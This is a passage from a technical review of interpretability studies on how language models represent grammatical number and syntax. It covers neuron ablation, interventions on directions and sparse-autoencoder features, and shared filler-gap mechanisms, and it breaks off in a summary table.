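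Lepori and colleagues tested their method for this risk on small transformers trained to do arithmetic. One learned to compute a² − b² (modulo 113), which can also be computed as (a + b)(a − b). The search found sets of neurons for a² and b², and removing either set reduced accuracy from 100% to below 1%. It found none for a + b or a − b, which is the correct result if the network doesn't use them.

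A second network had to compute a² + b, for which b² is irrelevant. This time the search returned a set for b². The set's outputs identified b² with only 54.9% accuracy (chance is 50%), but removing the set still destroyed the network's performance. The ablation alone would have made b² look essential. In the first task, the sets for a² and b² each contained over half of the parameters in the attention block, and removing that much of a small network can break it for many reasons. The random sets used as controls in GPT-2 guard against this kind of error.

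The circuit in Pythia-1B is less likely to be an artifact of the search, because its replacement values come from real sentences and it works with words that weren't used to find it. Yao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They left the circuit alone and replaced the values of all other hidden neurons in the same layers and positions with values from sentences with the opposite grammatical number. G barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.54. A second set of neurons in those layers is therefore unlikely to be doing the same job, but the test doesn't cover the weaker routes they had set aside, through neurons at the preposition and a head in layer 15.

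## Sparse features and directions as alternatives to neurons

The searches described so far, including those with learned masks, mostly look for individual units. But grammatical number may not have a unit of its own. One neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. A model can also spread one property over many neurons (distributed coding). Researchers have therefore also intervened on directions, which combine many units in fixed proportions, and on features, which are directions that an auxiliary network learns.

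### Number along a diagonal

Imagine a layer whose output has only two coordinates, with these values after four different nouns:

| Noun | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| cars | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| boy | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| car | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The sum of the two coordinates is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones, so a later layer can use it to select the right verb form. Coordinate 1 minus coordinate 2 separates people from things. Neither coordinate alone is enough to tell singular from plural. For example, coordinate 1 is 0 for both "cars" and "boy".

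Ablating coordinate 1 gives a confusing result here. The sum becomes 0 for "boys" and "car" but stays the same for "cars" and "boy", so the coordinate seems to matter only for plural people and singular things. Counterfactual replacement has problems too. Replacing coordinate 1 of "boys" with its value from "boy" lowers the sum from 2 to 0, only halfway to −2. Using the value from "car" instead gives (−2, 0), which is the activation for "car", so the intervention changes the noun from person to thing as well as from plural to singular.

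Intervening on the diagonal, a = (1, 1)/√2, avoids both problems. The formula that Boguraev and colleagues used, b + ((s − b) · a) a, replaces only the part of the activation b that lies along a. With "boys" as b and "car" as s, the result is (0, −2), the activation for "boy", so only the grammatical number has changed. In a layer with 768 coordinates that each carried an equal share of the grammatical number, replacing one coordinate would move the sum only 0.13% of the way to its value in s.

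### Changing a direction in an LSTM and in BERT

A linear probe already provides such a direction. Suppose a probe estimates the probability that the subject is plural as p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the network's state. Let t be 1 if the subject really is plural and 0 if it is singular. The gradient of the probe's usual training error with respect to h is (p − t)w, so a step that reduces the error is

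h′ = h + η(t − p)w

where η sets the size of the step. The state moves along w, and it moves further the more wrong the probe was.

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used a classifier's gradient in this way to correct the states of an LSTM while it processed difficult sentences, which greatly improved its accuracy on agreement. The gain shows that the LSTM uses the information the classifier found. However, the experimenter has to know the right answer to make the correction, so the LSTM might not have been able to recover the grammatical number unaided.

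The same approach works for properties other than number. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) tests whether BERT uses information about where a relative clause ends. In "The boys that the farmer likes ___", the missing verb is outside the clause and agrees with "boys". If an intervention makes BERT represent that position as inside the clause, BERT should more often make the error of choosing a verb that agrees with "farmer". Nothing should change when both nouns have the same number, or when the sentence has no relative clause. The intervention should also work when the direction comes from a different type of relative clause. These predictions are much more specific than a general loss of accuracy. Interventions on ten random subspaces served as a control. In the experiment, information about relative clauses did affect agreement.

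Directions differ in how much of a model's behaviour they explain. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* reports numerically stronger results for BERT than earlier work found. In the earlier work, changing a linear encoding influenced a model's output, but the output depended mostly on other representations, perhaps non-linear ones. In BERT, changing the linear encoding of the subject's number determined how well the model conjugated verbs.

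### One axis in six models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for a direction like this in six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The prompts combined a subject with an attractor of the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets". At the last word of each prompt, Schiffman recorded the activation and the gradient of the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". The rows of the matrix H are the activations minus their mean, and the rows of J are the gradients. A singular value decomposition of HJᵀ then finds directions along which the activations vary and to which the verb preference is sensitive.

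In every model, one direction far outweighed the rest. Schiffman then changed the activations in three ways: keeping only the part along this axis, removing that part, or flipping it. For an activation h with mean μ and an axis q of length 1, the flip is

h′ = h − 2[(h − μ) · q] q

In the two-dimensional example, with μ at zero, flipping the diagonal turns "boys" into "boy". The scores below give the probability that the model prefers plural verbs more strongly for a prompt with a plural subject than for one with a singular subject. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the preference is fully reversed.

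| Model | Unchanged | Axis only | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Flipping it repeatedly while the models wrote longer texts produced phrases like "all men is created equal". Flipping the axis also affected "has" and "have", which Schiffman had not used to find it.

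Removing the axis pushed the scores well below chance, and keeping only the axis improved every model's scores. The design of the prompts probably explains both results. The attractor always has the opposite number to the subject, so any information about the attractor outside the axis favours the wrong verb. This resembles the LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues, in which short-range units that tracked the number of the latest noun competed with the stored number of the subject.

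The axis comes from layer 11 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, layer 62 of 64 in Qwen2.5, and the last layer in GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2. After the last layer, a model does little more than turn the activation into word scores. One would expect to find a direction that controls the choice between a few verb forms this late in a model. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the models express their choice than of how they find the subject.

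The six models' activations have between 768 and 5,120 coordinates, so the models can't literally share this axis. To assess how similar their axes are, Schiffman compared where the same prompts fall along each one. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Some correlation is inevitable, because the position along the axis tracks the verb preference and all six models usually prefer the right verb. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effects of the subject's and attractor's number, which is better evidence of similarity, though not of a common mechanism.

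Yao and colleagues found a one-dimensional channel at an earlier point in Pythia-1B, in the attention head that carries the subject's number to the last word. Replacing the head's whole 256-dimensional output with its counterfactual value moved the verb 68% of the way to the other number. Replacing only the part along one trained direction moved it 71%, and replacing the other 255 dimensions moved it −3%, slightly the wrong way. A single direction could also carry the number in the layers before the head, but that direction appeared to change from layer to layer as the MLP blocks added information.

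### The dormant pathway objection

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that interventions on directions can be misleading in a way that replacing a whole component is not. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first tracks grammatical number, with 1 for "boys" and −1 for "boy", but no later part of the model uses it. The second is a dormant pathway, which would strongly affect the verb but is always 0. The model must therefore get the number from somewhere else.

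The activation is (−1, 0) for "boy" and (1, 0) for "boys". Replacing the diagonal part of the first with the diagonal part of the second gives (0, 1). This activates the second coordinate and changes the verb, so the diagonal seems to carry number. But replacing both coordinates gives (1, 0), which leaves the verb unchanged. The diagonal intervention changes the verb through a route that the model never uses. A direction trained to flip as many verbs as possible could easily do the same.

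In their 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. The two sides disagree about which explanations to reject, but the example shows that changing the verb's form by intervening on a direction isn't enough to establish that the model normally uses that direction.

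We can check for a dormant pathway by also replacing the rest of the activation on its own. In the example, replacing the part along the other diagonal gives (0, −1), which moves the verb just as far in the opposite direction. The two effects cancel, so replacing the whole activation does nothing. In the attention head that Yao and colleagues studied, the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect, so a dormant pathway is unlikely to explain that result.

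Schiffman's method also has some built-in protection. In the example, the activations vary only along the first coordinate and the gradients point only along the second, so HJᵀ is zero and the method finds no axis. But flipping a real axis can still create unusual activations, and Schiffman notes that the tests don't rule this out.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find a direction, each of these methods needs sentences that already differ in the property of interest. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions at once without being told what to look for. It approximates an activation x as a sum of a few of them:

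x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a direction, or feature, and fᵢ measures how active that feature is. The activities can't be negative, and most are 0 for any given word. The vector b is constant, and ε is the remaining error. Training makes ε small while penalising the sum of the activities. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the autoencoders for Pythia-70M have 32,768 features, 64 times the activation's 512 coordinates. To intervene on a feature, researchers change fᵢ and add the change times vᵢ to the activation.

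Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing, but training rewards sparseness rather than meaning. In the table of four nouns, a feature for plurals and a feature for people would both be active for "boys", with activities totalling 2.83. A single feature for plural people could describe the same activation with an activity of 2, so the penalty favours it. The autoencoder would then learn four narrow features and none for number in general.

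Something similar seems to happen in Pythia-70M. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that one of its plural features is most active on nouns like "men", "women" and "employees", another on objects such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on nouns related to art, religion and communication. They also found pairs of features that behaved almost identically, and suspect that the autoencoder split one feature into two.

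Their controls give further reasons for caution. Autoencoders trained on an untrained copy of Pythia-70M explained about as much of the variance in its activations as those trained on the finished model, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features matter. Removing a single feature from the vector that an attention head at the last word uses to find the subject weakened the transfer of grammatical number by more than half for about 11.0% of the features, but removing a random direction did so for 11.6% of the directions.

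One feature had a strong effect that the model doesn't use. When Solinsky and Pakhomov activated it at the last word of phrases like "the dogs that the woman sees", it consistently promoted plural verbs. In ordinary runs, however, its activity at that word followed the grammatical number of "woman" rather than that of "dogs", the subject of the next verb. They concluded that anyone who intervenes on a feature must also check that its normal values differ between singular and plural subjects.

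### How many features and how many neurons

*Sparse Feature Circuits* made the case for features with a comparison on four kinds of agreement sentence in Pythia-70M. The measure, called faithfulness, is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the preference for the right verb. To get m(circuit), the experimenters set everything outside the circuit to its average, and for m(nothing) they average everything. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the averaged model's is 0, faithfulness is 75%. Fewer than 100 features and error terms were enough for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed for half of it. Ablating a few features was also enough to destroy agreement, while the same effect took hundreds of neurons.

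The comparison favours features in two ways. First, some of the "features" are error terms, each a whole vector with 512 coordinates, and removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model. Second, the neurons are coordinates of the outputs of layers and their parts, not hidden MLP neurons. As explained earlier, there is little reason to expect individual coordinates of such outputs to mean anything.

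Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same four kinds of sentence with hidden MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. Circuits made of autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller, but part of that advantage came from the method used to rank units. The usual method averages gradients over several steps between two activations. They replaced it with the single-gradient method described in *RelP* (2025), which Yao and colleagues also used. About 200 hidden neurons, out of 458,752 at each word position, then achieved nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Autoencoder features for the MLP blocks gave similar results.

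Hidden neurons also outperformed output coordinates in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where using wider autoencoders in the comparison made little difference. The older result therefore depended mostly on which values were counted as neurons. Another advantage of hidden neurons for locating agreement is that they are part of the model, so there is no error term and no second network to train.

Even a small circuit can be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues still consider their circuits too large for a person to interpret easily, and keeping over 80% of performance required about 100,000 connections between neurons. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so attention still operates outside them. Features have a similar problem. The diagram in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for agreement across a relative clause has 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but its faithfulness is only 21%.

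Two hundred neurons could also control agreement while each responds to other things. Crowdworkers rated sparse features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons in Pythia-70M, but those neurons were again output coordinates, so the ratings don't show how hidden neurons would compare.

### Plural as the marked value

Features have been most informative about how models distinguish singular from plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B mark plural nouns and leave singular ones unmarked as the default, a system linguists call privative.

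To test this, they measured verb preference over 367 pairs of verb forms, because a single pair such as "is" and "are" differs from other verbs in ways unrelated to number. They then replaced the value of a feature of the subject with its value from the matching sentence with the other number. The table shows how far this replacement moved the verb preference towards that of the other sentence, for the strongest plural feature in each model's word embeddings.

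| Subject and sentence | Change | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the **man** in the park | plural to singular | 63% | 47% | 33% |
| | singular to plural | 26% | 25% | 67% |
| the **man** that the dog sees | plural to singular | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| | singular to plural | 21% | 26% | 69% |
| the man that the **dog** | plural to singular | 74% | 110% | 88% |
| | singular to plural | 19% | 37% | 96% |

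In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural mark worked much better than adding it. Nearly all the features that passed the threshold in the embeddings were plural. The only singular feature in the embeddings was in Llama, although Pythia had some singular features in later layers.

The absence of singular features is weak evidence that a model treats singular as the default, because an autoencoder may learn only a plural feature even when the model marks both. For example, if a model marks singular as −1 and plural as 1, the autoencoder can write this as −1 + 2f, where f is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones. The constant −1 already gives the singular value, so the autoencoder doesn't need a singular feature.

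The difference between removing and adding plural features is better evidence for a singular default. In Pythia's sentences with a relative clause after the subject, removing each of eight plural features shifted the model's choice of verb by 20% to 64%, for a total of 360%. Adding them one at a time to singular nouns shifted it by only 3% to 21%. It thus seems to take several plural features together to move the model from a singular verb to a plural one, as expected if singular is the default. The plural-detecting neurons that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B without an autoencoder are also consistent with this. In Llama, adding plural features had the larger effect in all three kinds of sentence, so the evidence for a default there is mostly the lack of singular features.

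Solinsky and Pakhomov also traced how the singular default works in Pythia-70M. A feature that promotes singular verbs is active unless a plural subject suppresses it, and this suppression mattered more than any direct promotion of plural verbs. They could not determine what activates the singular feature. When words separate the subject and verb, the subject's plural marking also has an effect through the word right after the subject. There it suppresses a singular feature that would otherwise suppress a feature promoting plural verbs.

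This second route can explain some agreement errors. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother". But Pythia-70M copies the plural-verb feature from "boys" to every later word in the clause, including "mother", where it competes with the correct singular verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature at "mother", the model's preference for singular verbs increased. There is no equally strong feature for singular nouns, so "The boy that the mothers" causes less interference. Finlayson and colleagues had observed the same imbalance in GPT-2 Medium.

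## Units selected by grammatical contrasts, then ablated

Nearly all the experiments so far concern agreement, mostly between subject and verb, so they don't show whether the same units are also involved in other parts of grammar. In 2025, Kryvosheieva and colleagues examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models, treating each coordinate of a layer's output as a unit. For each phenomenon, they selected the units that responded most differently to correct and incorrect sentences and removed them to see whether the model made more mistakes. They then compared the selected units across phenomena.

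### A localiser from brain imaging

The selection method comes from neuroscience, where researchers define the brain's language regions by their responses rather than their anatomy. They scan people reading sentences and lists of non-words, and look for the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences. Neuroscientists call such a contrast a localiser.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted this test to language models. They ran each model on 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND", and recorded every coordinate of every layer's output. Llama 3 8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 such units. They ranked the units by Welch's t:

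t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average responses to the two kinds of input, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of inputs. With 240 inputs of each kind, a difference of 0.2 between the averages gives a t of 2.2 if the standard deviations are 1, but a t of 11 if they are 0.2. Units whose responses differ reliably therefore rank higher, even if the difference is small.

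Mistral 7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so after AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated a random 1% of units, but when they ablated the top 1% instead, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Across ten models, ablating just the top 0.125% of units noticeably lowered scores on two grammar benchmarks and one benchmark of general language understanding.

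*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) disputes that these units form a language network. It argues that the localiser may have picked out outlier neurons, and that zero ablation can do harm for reasons unrelated to a unit's importance. Output like "foolfoolfool" fits this explanation at least as well as the loss of a language system. The contrast is also too broad for studying syntax, because sentences and non-word lists differ in vocabulary, meaning and grammar.

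### Sixty-seven narrower contrasts

Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the non-words with minimal pairs from BLiMP, a benchmark that has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 phenomena in 12 categories. The categories cover determiner-noun agreement ("these books" versus "this books"), anaphor agreement ("the girl saw herself" versus "the girl saw himself"), questions, ellipsis and words like "any", among others. The models range from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Mistral 7B.

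For each phenomenon, they recorded each unit's activation at the last token of every sentence and took its absolute value. They then computed a t-statistic for each unit, comparing correct with incorrect sentences, and kept the top 1% of units. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 2,560 units, so they kept 870 units per phenomenon.

This procedure tends to miss the kind of number unit described in earlier sections. Suppose a unit's value is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and stays the same until the end of the sentence. Its value is then 1 in both "The boys greet the guy" and "The boys greets the guy", so its t is zero. If its value depended on the verb instead of the subject, taking absolute values would remove the difference between 1 and −1. The localiser favours units that respond to the mistake after the model has read it, which may not be the ones that help the model predict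 the right verb. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical knowledge involves more than detecting violations.

### Consistent selection, uneven effects

To check that the selection was reliable, they split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and selected units from each half separately. Averaged over the models, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, whereas two random selections would share 1%.

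As a control, they took only correct sentences, labelled half of them "incorrect" at random, and repeated the procedure. The overlap was 1.03%, so the method doesn't pick the same highly variable units whatever the labels are. This doesn't show that the units respond to grammar, because the real pairs could also differ in other ways, such as how common their word combinations are. Tests on other material are more informative about that. Units selected with BLiMP overlapped significantly with units selected from three other sets of sentences (p = 0.031), including those of Linzen and colleagues and of Gulordava and colleagues. Two tests of determiner-noun agreement also shared 86% of their units, although one creates the error by changing the noun and the other the determiner.

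None of this shows that the models use the selected units. To test whether they do, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units on one half of the sentence pairs, ablated them, and measured accuracy on the other half. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, over all phenomena and models.

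| Units removed | Replacement | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 1% | mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Zeroing the selected 0.5% or 1% of units does about five times as much damage as zeroing random ones. At 5%, zeroing random units is nearly as harmful as zeroing the selected ones.

The row for mean ablation is harder to interpret. Kryvosheieva and colleagues set every selected unit to the same value, the average over all units in all layers, whereas mean ablation usually sets each unit to its own average. In five of the seven models, this value is so close to zero that the check nearly repeats the original experiment. The damage from ablating random units should therefore have stayed about the same in those five, and most of its rise from 1.68 to 5.82 must come from Gemma and GPT-2 XL. In these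 two models, the value can apparently do a lot of damage whichever units are set to it.

The loss also varied widely between models, with an average of 7.61 points. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, but DeepSeek 7B lost only 0.76. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss falls to 3.9 points. The evidence that models depend on these units is strong for Gemma and Mistral and modest or weak for the rest.

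The effects may be small partly because the localiser selects units by their activations at the last token. A left-to-right model calculates a sentence's probability from the predictions it makes before that token, so removing the units only there could not have changed any score. The losses must come from what the units do at earlier words, which the localiser ignores. This may also explain why phenomena with more consistent selections didn't show larger losses.

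The ablations don't show how specific the units are, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each set only on the phenomenon they had used to select it. Removing the units for determiner-noun agreement might impair the model's handling of ellipsis or arithmetic just as much.

### Which phenomena share units

With 67 phenomena, there are 2,211 pairs to compare. The overlap in selected units ranged from 86% for the two determiner-noun tests to 0.05% for a test of agreement across a distractor and one of question formation. Agreement stood out from the other categories:

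| Kind of agreement | Average overlap within the category |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.9% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% |
| Anaphor | 23.1% |

The units for different kinds of agreement also overlapped, by 15% to 23% on average, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. Phenomena in the same category don't always share units. The quantifier tests, for example, had very little overlap, although each gave consistent selections. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for the models, while some of the other groupings from linguistic theory are not.

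Some of the overlap could arise because the units for different phenomena are in the same layers. In a separate search over the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, the units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were mostly in the final layers, while those for ellipsis and quantifiers were mostly in the first ones. If the units for two phenomena were chosen at random from the same fifth of the layers, the phenomena would share 5% of their units instead of 1%. Layer position might explain much of the overlap between agreement and other phenomena, but probably not an overlap of 23%. Residual connections can also inflate the overlap, as in earlier comparisons.

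A second control tested whether the agreement units respond specifically to syntax. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in correct sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The agreement units included 13.3% of the units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. This is somewhat below the overlap between kinds of agreement, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues infer that the agreement units mainly capture syntactic distinctions.

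The same figure also supports a less favourable reading, that some of the agreement units may respond to any unexpected word. They overlapped more with units for word substitutions (13.3%) than with units for other grammatical phenomena (6% to 8%), whereas we would expect the opposite if they mainly tracked syntax. A wrong verb form and a randomly chosen noun both make a sentence less predictable, which could explain the overlap. One could test this by matching the ungrammatical and altered sentences for surprisal and then comparing the selections again.

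The comparisons across languages used only Gemma. Agreement phenomena in English and Russian shared 10% of their units on average, and those in English and Chinese shared 2%. The Chinese figure is hard to compare with the Russian one because Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects. The Chinese tests instead cover pronouns and classifiers. Classifiers are words that link numerals to nouns, and the choice of classifier depends on features like the noun's shape.

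For subject-verb agreement alone, Kryvosheieva and colleagues had pairs in 90 languages. The overlap reached 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech and was zero for Tamil and Breton, among others. The increase in overlap with syntactic similarity was measured across the 57 languages with complete records of their syntactic features. But languages with similar syntax are often related and have many similar words, so shared vocabulary may explain part of the trend, as it may for the English and French neurons of Mueller and colleagues.

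All these overlaps are correlational because they compare lists of selected units. The ablations show that some models rely on the units on a list, but not that they rely on the units two lists share. Testing this would require removing only the units shared by subject-verb and anaphor agreement, then checking whether performance drops on both but not on ellipsis.

### Are there general syntax units?

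No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take their results as evidence against general syntax units, meaning units that support many kinds of grammatical computation.

But requiring a unit to be on all 67 lists is very strict. Even for a single phenomenon, two halves of the data disagreed on 5% to 37% of the units. If a unit had a 95% chance of making each list, independently of the others, it would have only a 3% chance of making all 67. One unit in Gemma was on 52 lists, far more than chance could produce, which suggests a fairly general role. The data support the weaker conclusion that most units that respond strongly to one kind of error respond less strongly to most others.

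Studies that intervene on larger parts of a model find more sharing. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) examines sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual position. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. In "I know that the man liked", the object is missing, and a word like "him" should follow. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "liked" the gap. The same relation occurs in clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"), relative clauses and several other constructions.

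They trained one direction in the activations of Pythia models to turn a sentence without a gap into one with a gap. Replacing the part of an activation along this direction should make the model expect a full stop instead of "him". They measured the effect as

log [ p(him) / p(.) before × p(.) / p(him) after ]

If "him" starts out 8 times as probable as the full stop and ends up a quarter as probable, the score is log(8 × 4), or about 3.5.

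In the main test, they trained the direction on six constructions and applied it to a seventh. The effect carried over to the seventh significantly better than to two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other had the same possible continuations as the gap sentences but no filler, so the direction can't have worked just by promoting full stops. Transfer was weaker when one construction used "who" and the other "what", although that difference doesn't affect the syntax. It was also weak between sentences with one clause and sentences with two. Rarer constructions tended to benefit more from directions trained on others, perhaps because they appear too rarely in training for a model to develop a separate mechanism.

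These results conflict with those of Kryvosheieva and colleagues less than they might seem to. Filler-gap sentences share a mechanism, but the weak transfer to agreement suggests that it isn't a general mechanism for syntax. The localiser may have failed to single out filler-gap sentences as a category because, as noted earlier, constructions can share a direction without sharing their strongest coordinates.

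In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) located the filler-gap mechanism more precisely. They replaced the outputs of whole attention heads and MLP blocks with their counterfactual values, a method that requires no training. In Pythia-1B, the same three heads in layers 7 and 9 carried information about the filler to the last word across constructions. The pattern did not appear in control sentences about capital cities, where a similar distance separates the relevant words.

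Kumon and Yanaka looked for an equivalent in sentences with "any" and "ever", which need an earlier word like "no" or "if", and found none. Different heads and MLP blocks mattered in different constructions, so whether related constructions share components seems to depend on the phenomenon. They suggest that "any" and "ever" depend on meaning as well as syntax, in ways that vary with the construction.

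Next, they multiplied the outputs of the three filler-gap heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy rose on most filler-gap tests, including those with types of gap they had not used to find the heads. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose too, but only in sentences with a distractor inside a prepositional phrase or relative clause. It did not noticeably improve on other categories, such as binding and quantifiers. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may help with hierarchical structure more generally.

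This is the best evidence in these studies that agreement and filler-gap sentences share components. However, Yao and colleagues found that information about the subject's number passes mainly through a head in layer 13 of the same model, so the heads in layers 7 and 9 probably help agreement in some other way, perhaps by marking which words belong to the intervening phrase. Agreement and filler-gap sentences could also use different dimensions of the same head's output, which has 256 dimensions in this model.

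Kumon and Yanaka also tested directions trained with Boguraev and colleagues' method. The directions worked much less well on sentences with entirely new vocabulary, while replacing whole components gave similar results on old and new words. The transfer that Boguraev and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on words shared by their constructions. The shared heads are firmer evidence for a common filler-gap mechanism than this transfer is.

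*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models use largely separate components for grammars based on hierarchical structure and for artificial grammars based on word order alone. The components for hierarchical grammars did not depend on the sentences being meaningful. Such components could serve many constructions without being among the top 1% for any particular error.

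For attention heads, too, a strong response to syntax doesn't guarantee a strong effect on behaviour. Timkey (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, intervened on heads whose attention follows syntactic relations, such as from a verb to its subject. The interventions affected syntactic predictions significantly more than interventions on random heads did, but only on one of two measures. Timkey concludes that syntactic information can also travel by routes other than these heads.

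### Selecting units by other statistics

Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe an earlier index that scores a unit by how strongly it separates correct from incorrect sentences for one phenomenon relative to the others. Ablating high-scoring units made models worse at predicting grammatical sentences. But the index can't identify general syntax units, because a unit that responded equally to every kind of error would get a low score.

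Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, selected units without using grammatical errors. They studied the inputs to the nonlinear function σ in the hidden neurons of MLP blocks. Older networks often used a function that turns every negative input into 0, but newer ones mostly use smooth functions that can output negative values. GELU, for example, turns −0.5 into −0.154 and −3 into −0.004, so a neuron's output can differ between two words even if both give it a negative input.

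For most neurons, these inputs roughly follow a bell curve over ordinary text. Kong and colleagues measured how far each neuron departs from that curve and selected the top 1% in each layer. They then set only the negative inputs of these neurons to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, this sharply lowered accuracy on BLiMP and on a second grammar benchmark.

Their controls address the question of specificity that Kryvosheieva and colleagues left open. Besides random neurons, they used a set chosen so that intervening on it damaged the prediction of ordinary text as much as intervening on the selected neurons did. In Llama, matching that damage required the same intervention on the 40% of neurons closest to the bell curve. This left grammar largely intact but raised the error rate on eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension by about 11 points. Intervening on the selected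 1% raised that rate by only about 4 points but did more harm to grammar. This double dissociation makes a general breakdown of the model an unlikely explanation for the grammatical errors.

Ablating the same small set of neurons affected many phenomena, including ellipsis, agreement and filler-gap sentences. The neurons may be general syntax units, or they may only help the model tell function words apart. In Llama, ablation mainly impaired the prediction of determiners, auxiliaries, punctuation and similar items. One neuron in a Pythia model separated words like "for" and "the", which otherwise had similar activations. Losing such distinctions could impair many kinds of grammar, even if the neurons play no part in relating a verb to its subject. Ablating neurons in the first few layers did the most harm, which is consistent with this explanation.

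In *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Chinese versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on text in which phrases and sentences recur at fixed intervals. If a phrase ends every four characters, the activity of a unit that tracks phrases should rise and fall every four characters. They selected units that responded at the rates of both phrases and sentences, and checked that their activity followed syntactic depth even after accounting for length. Fewer than 0.4% of units qualified, 1,337 in Llama 2 and 1,681 in Llama 3.

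Removing these units reduced accuracy on a Chinese reading-comprehension test to near chance, while removing random units from the same layers had no significant effect. Unlike the t-test on minimal pairs, this method can find units that track structure in correct sentences. But reading comprehension requires much more than syntax, and a model that had stopped working would also score at chance. Testing the same ablation on minimal pairs and on tasks that need little grammar, as Kong and colleagues did, would help to show whether the damage is specific to syntax.

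## What an effect on agreement can and cannot establish

If changing a unit changes the verb, then the unit's value can influence the verb. The experimenter changed nothing else, so this much is certain. Most studies go further and conclude that a model needs the unit, that the unit carries grammatical number, or that a set of units is the model's mechanism for agreement. How well an experiment supports these stronger claims depends on four choices, which the main studies made differently:

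| Study | Unit | Replacement value | Measure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakretz and colleagues, 2019 | LSTM cell | zero | accuracy | all other cells; random groups |
| Finlayson and colleagues, 2021 | coordinate of a layer's output | counterfactual | relative change in the probability ratio | a model with random weights |
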